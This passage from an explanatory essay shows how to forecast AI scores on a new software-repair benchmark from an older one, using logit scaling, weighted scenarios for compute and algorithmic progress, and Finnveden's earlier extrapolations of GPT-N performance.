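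Subtracting a fixed 3 logits also works only if a gain on A comes with an equal gain on B. Costa checked this for the multiple-choice test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models with scores on both. One logit on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 logits on MMLU-Pro, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.16. One percentage point corresponded to 1.31 points, so a constant gap between these two tests is plausible in logits but not in percentage points.

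Six models are too few to settle the matter, however. Costa calculates that a sample like this would reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from equal gains, and that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 shared models, or 31 for METR's two sets of tasks. In the invented example, the two-year forecast would fall from 45% to 33% if gains on B were 0.79 times those on A, and rise to 55% if they were 1.16 times. The four shared models all score between 42 and 60% on A, too narrow a range to show which ratio is right. Testing older, weaker models on B wouldn't help much, because they would score near zero.

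### Weighing the causes of the trend

So far the forecast assumes that progress continues at 1.2 logits a year. Whether it will depends on what causes progress, which the shapes of the two curves don't show. Even at that steady pace, A's curve will flatten while B's gets steeper for another two years. Ge and colleagues derived their plateau from fitted curves, but they too concluded that the main question was whether there would be another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

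Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute (the computing power used to train a model) held fixed, better algorithms would raise capability scores by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 units for the whole trend. If the same proportions hold for software repair, algorithms account for 0.65 of the 1.2 logits and growth in training compute for the other 0.55. The split is very uncertain because it relies on three families of Llama models, and Ho and colleagues' range for the algorithmic part runs from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

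The forecaster then assigns probabilities to what might happen to each part:

- Computing power keeps growing as before (80%), or stops growing because chips, electricity or money run short (20%).
- Algorithms keep improving as before (50%), improve half as fast because current training methods are running out of easy gains (20%), or improve twice as fast because AI does much of the research (30%).

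The 30% is the product of two guesses, a 60% chance that AI can do most of a researcher's work early enough to matter and a 50% chance that this would double the pace. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute split the problem similarly in a pilot survey, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

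| Computing power | Algorithms | Probability | Logits a year | B in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | Half as fast | 4% | 0.33 | 13% |
| Stops growing | As before | 10% | 0.65 | 21% |
| Keeps growing | Half as fast | 16% | 0.88 | 30% |
| Keeps growing | As before | 40% | 1.2 | 45% |
| Stops growing | Twice as fast | 6% | 1.3 | 50% |
| Keeps growing | Twice as fast | 24% | 1.85 | 75% |

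The first three rows are slowdowns, with a combined weight of 30%. The next two are roughly a continuation, at 46%, and the last is an acceleration, at 24%. In the fifth row, two large changes offset each other, so we couldn't conclude from a steady trend that its causes hadn't changed.

The table multiplies the probabilities as if the two causes were independent, but they aren't quite. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so the scenario in the fifth row probably has less than a 6% chance. Every change in the table also begins today. If the acceleration began a year from now, B would reach 61% in two years instead of 75%.

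The forecaster then allows for measurement error, both in B's difficulty and in the past trend, where the error is 0.2 logits a year. If the trend holds steady, these errors alone give an 80% range of 33–58% for B in two years. Adding the six scenarios widens the range to 21–77% but leaves the median at 45%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the pace of progress rather than the change of test, so finding more shared models would help less than knowing what drives the trend.

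Outsiders have little data linking training compute to time horizons. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models released in 2026 has a compute estimate. The AI Futures Project's original model nevertheless forecast progress from its causes, by tracking "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. According to AI Futures Project updates, the model used time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

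Governments publish scenarios of this kind too. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. A forecaster can use these scenarios to check that a forecast hasn't left out a possibility, but still has to estimate how likely each one is.

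The best-known published weights are easy to misread as probabilities. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the question was what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who expected a clear outcome but had no idea which of two scenarios it would be would answer 50% for each, and those answers would be probabilities. Someone certain that progress would land on the border between the two would give the same answers, but as a prediction of how the panel would split.

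A later LEAP survey shows why a forecast should leave ample room for faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, made when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the old long-run pace. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

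### If Test B needs a second skill

Suppose the tasks in B also require the model to work out what a customer wants from a long and contradictory exchange of messages, a skill that A doesn't test. The forecaster guesses that 70% of progress on B will come from the skill A measures and 30% from this second skill.

If the second skill improves by only 0.4 logits a year, because developers rarely train for it, B rises by 0.96 logits a year and reaches 34% in two years. If it improves by 2.4 logits a year, B rises by 1.56 logits a year and reaches 63%. Treating these two rates as the ends of another 80% range widens the overall forecast only a little, from 21–77% to 18–78%. That assumes the second skill is as likely to improve quickly as slowly. If the forecaster has reason to expect slow improvement, the median should also be lower.

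A correlation between two tests is weak evidence that they measure the same skill, since scores can rise together for years simply because developers are working on both. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations scored on the same 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, which suggests one general ability. But newer models tend to do better on everything, and when Zhu removed the effect of release date, the share of common variation explained by the main factor fell by 14.9 percentage points.

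Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted those scores slightly better than one factor did with linear methods, which had the lowest errors, but worse with decision-tree methods. A single scale is thus a reasonable starting point for B, though it loses some information.

Predictions seem to lose little accuracy between tests of the same subject. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 models from one mathematics test and used those estimates to predict which questions each model would get right on another. It scored the predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering of the questions gets 1. The averages were above 0.81 within a test and between 0.77 and 0.81 across tests. This is encouraging for a forecast that crosses between two tests of software repair, but the predictions were for models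 already tested, not for models two years away.

### Two simpler forecasts

Many people would skip these steps and draw a straight line through the percentages. Others would ignore benchmark A and use only the scores on B.

| Method | A in 1 year | A in 2 years | B in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked forecast | 78 to 83% | 86 to 94% | 45% (21 to 77%) |
| Straight line in points | 89% | 118% | 8% |
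| Fresh start on B, in logits | | | 9% (under 1% to 76%) |

The straight line on A works fairly well for one year but passes 100% in the second. On B, the straight line forecasts too little progress. The four scores, in order of release, are 4, 7, 4 and 6%, so the line through them is almost flat.

Switching to logits doesn't fix the fresh start, because seven months of scores near zero contain almost no information about the slope. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work that found forecasting especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. The fresh start's range reflects this uncertainty by covering three quarters of the scale, but its median is misleading on its own. A reader who saw only "9% in two years" would conclude that the models were barely improving, when the same models had nearly doubled their score on A in a year.

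The comparison favours the linked forecast because the example assumes that A's trend carries over to B, so it shows how far apart the methods can be but not which is more accurate. If B mostly needs the second skill, the fresh start could be more accurate. Ho and colleagues similarly think that using their own scale to forecast a single benchmark may help most when few models have taken the test, but say that extending the benchmark's own scores may be better if it depends on different abilities. It makes sense to rely on A when B is new and shift towards B's own trend as its scores rise above 10 or 20%.

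### Finnveden's extrapolations

Lukas Finnveden did several of these steps in 2020, before most of today's benchmarks existed. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) started from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which gave the scores of eight models of different sizes on dozens of tests. Finnveden sorted the tests into categories and rescaled each score so that random guessing counted as 0 and the highest possible score as 1:

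rescaled score = (s − g) / (c − g)

where s is the score, g the score from guessing and c the ceiling. Nobody had audited the ceilings, so Finnveden guessed them. Where a human score was available, the ceiling was about 5% above it, and for translation it was 55% on the usual scale.

The horizontal axis showed how well each model predicted the next piece of text, which Finnveden converted into computing power using OpenAI's published scaling laws. The forecast therefore depended on how much computing power developers used, and did not predict when they would use it. Because noisy early data can't show where an S-curve will bend, Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves. Finnveden concluded that models would more likely than not come close to the maximum after a further 100,000-fold to million-fold increase in training compute. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020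 prices, but Finnveden expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce this to perhaps $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a much larger model. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) added them to the old chart without refitting the curves. The average over all categories was on the predicted curve, but individual categories missed theirs. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was above its curve, and question answering was below. Finnveden gave the average little weight, because the mix of tests was arbitrary and two years of better algorithms should have put PaLM above the curve. In the follow-up, Finnveden also calls the ceilings hunches and says that using S-curves "was never that well-motivated".

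This result is a reason for caution in forecasting Test B, because errors can't cancel out when there is only one test. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found the same pattern in a larger set of models. Overall scores followed a fairly smooth S-curve across five orders of magnitude of computing power, while individual tasks were harder to predict.

Finnveden also noted in 2022 that newer, harder tests such as MMLU would be more informative than the old ones, which were nearly solved. But the follow-up used only the old tests and didn't estimate how much harder the new ones were. The original essay had already warned that screening out questions that current models can answer makes it unclear how a given score relates to useful work.

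### Which steps have been tested

Extending an aggregate trend has the most evidence, from Finnveden's check against PaLM and Ho and colleagues' one-year test, though each tested only a single forecast of averages. Costa's six models and the mathematics tests in *Beyond Scores* support the link between an old test and its successor, but those models already had scores on the second test. Neither study predicted how future models would score on a new test.

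Using logits is partly a matter of convenience, since Ho and colleagues found that a simpler curve fitted their data about as well. Audits find faulty tasks, but forecasters still have to use judgement to set a range for the ceiling, and FrontierMath shows how wrong a first estimate can be.

The weights on slowdown and acceleration and the 70/30 split between skills rest on reasoning alone. Raising the chance that AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress from 30% to 50%, and lowering the chances of the other two possibilities by ten points each, moves the average forecast for B from 47% to 54%. Sarma and colleagues conclude in their review of forecasting methods that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether such probabilities are well calibrated. They advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around a single estimate. In the example,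 this would mean preparing for both a score of 21% and a score of 77%, and treating 45% as only the middle of the range.

None of these forecasters carried a trend from an old benchmark to a named successor and then scored the forecast. This would not be hard to do with past pairs of benchmarks. A researcher could take the scores known on the day a successor came out, fix the method and the weights in advance, and compare the forecast with models' scores one and two years later. Costa's checklist includes a frozen test of this kind. The test would have to cover little-used successors as well as famous ones.
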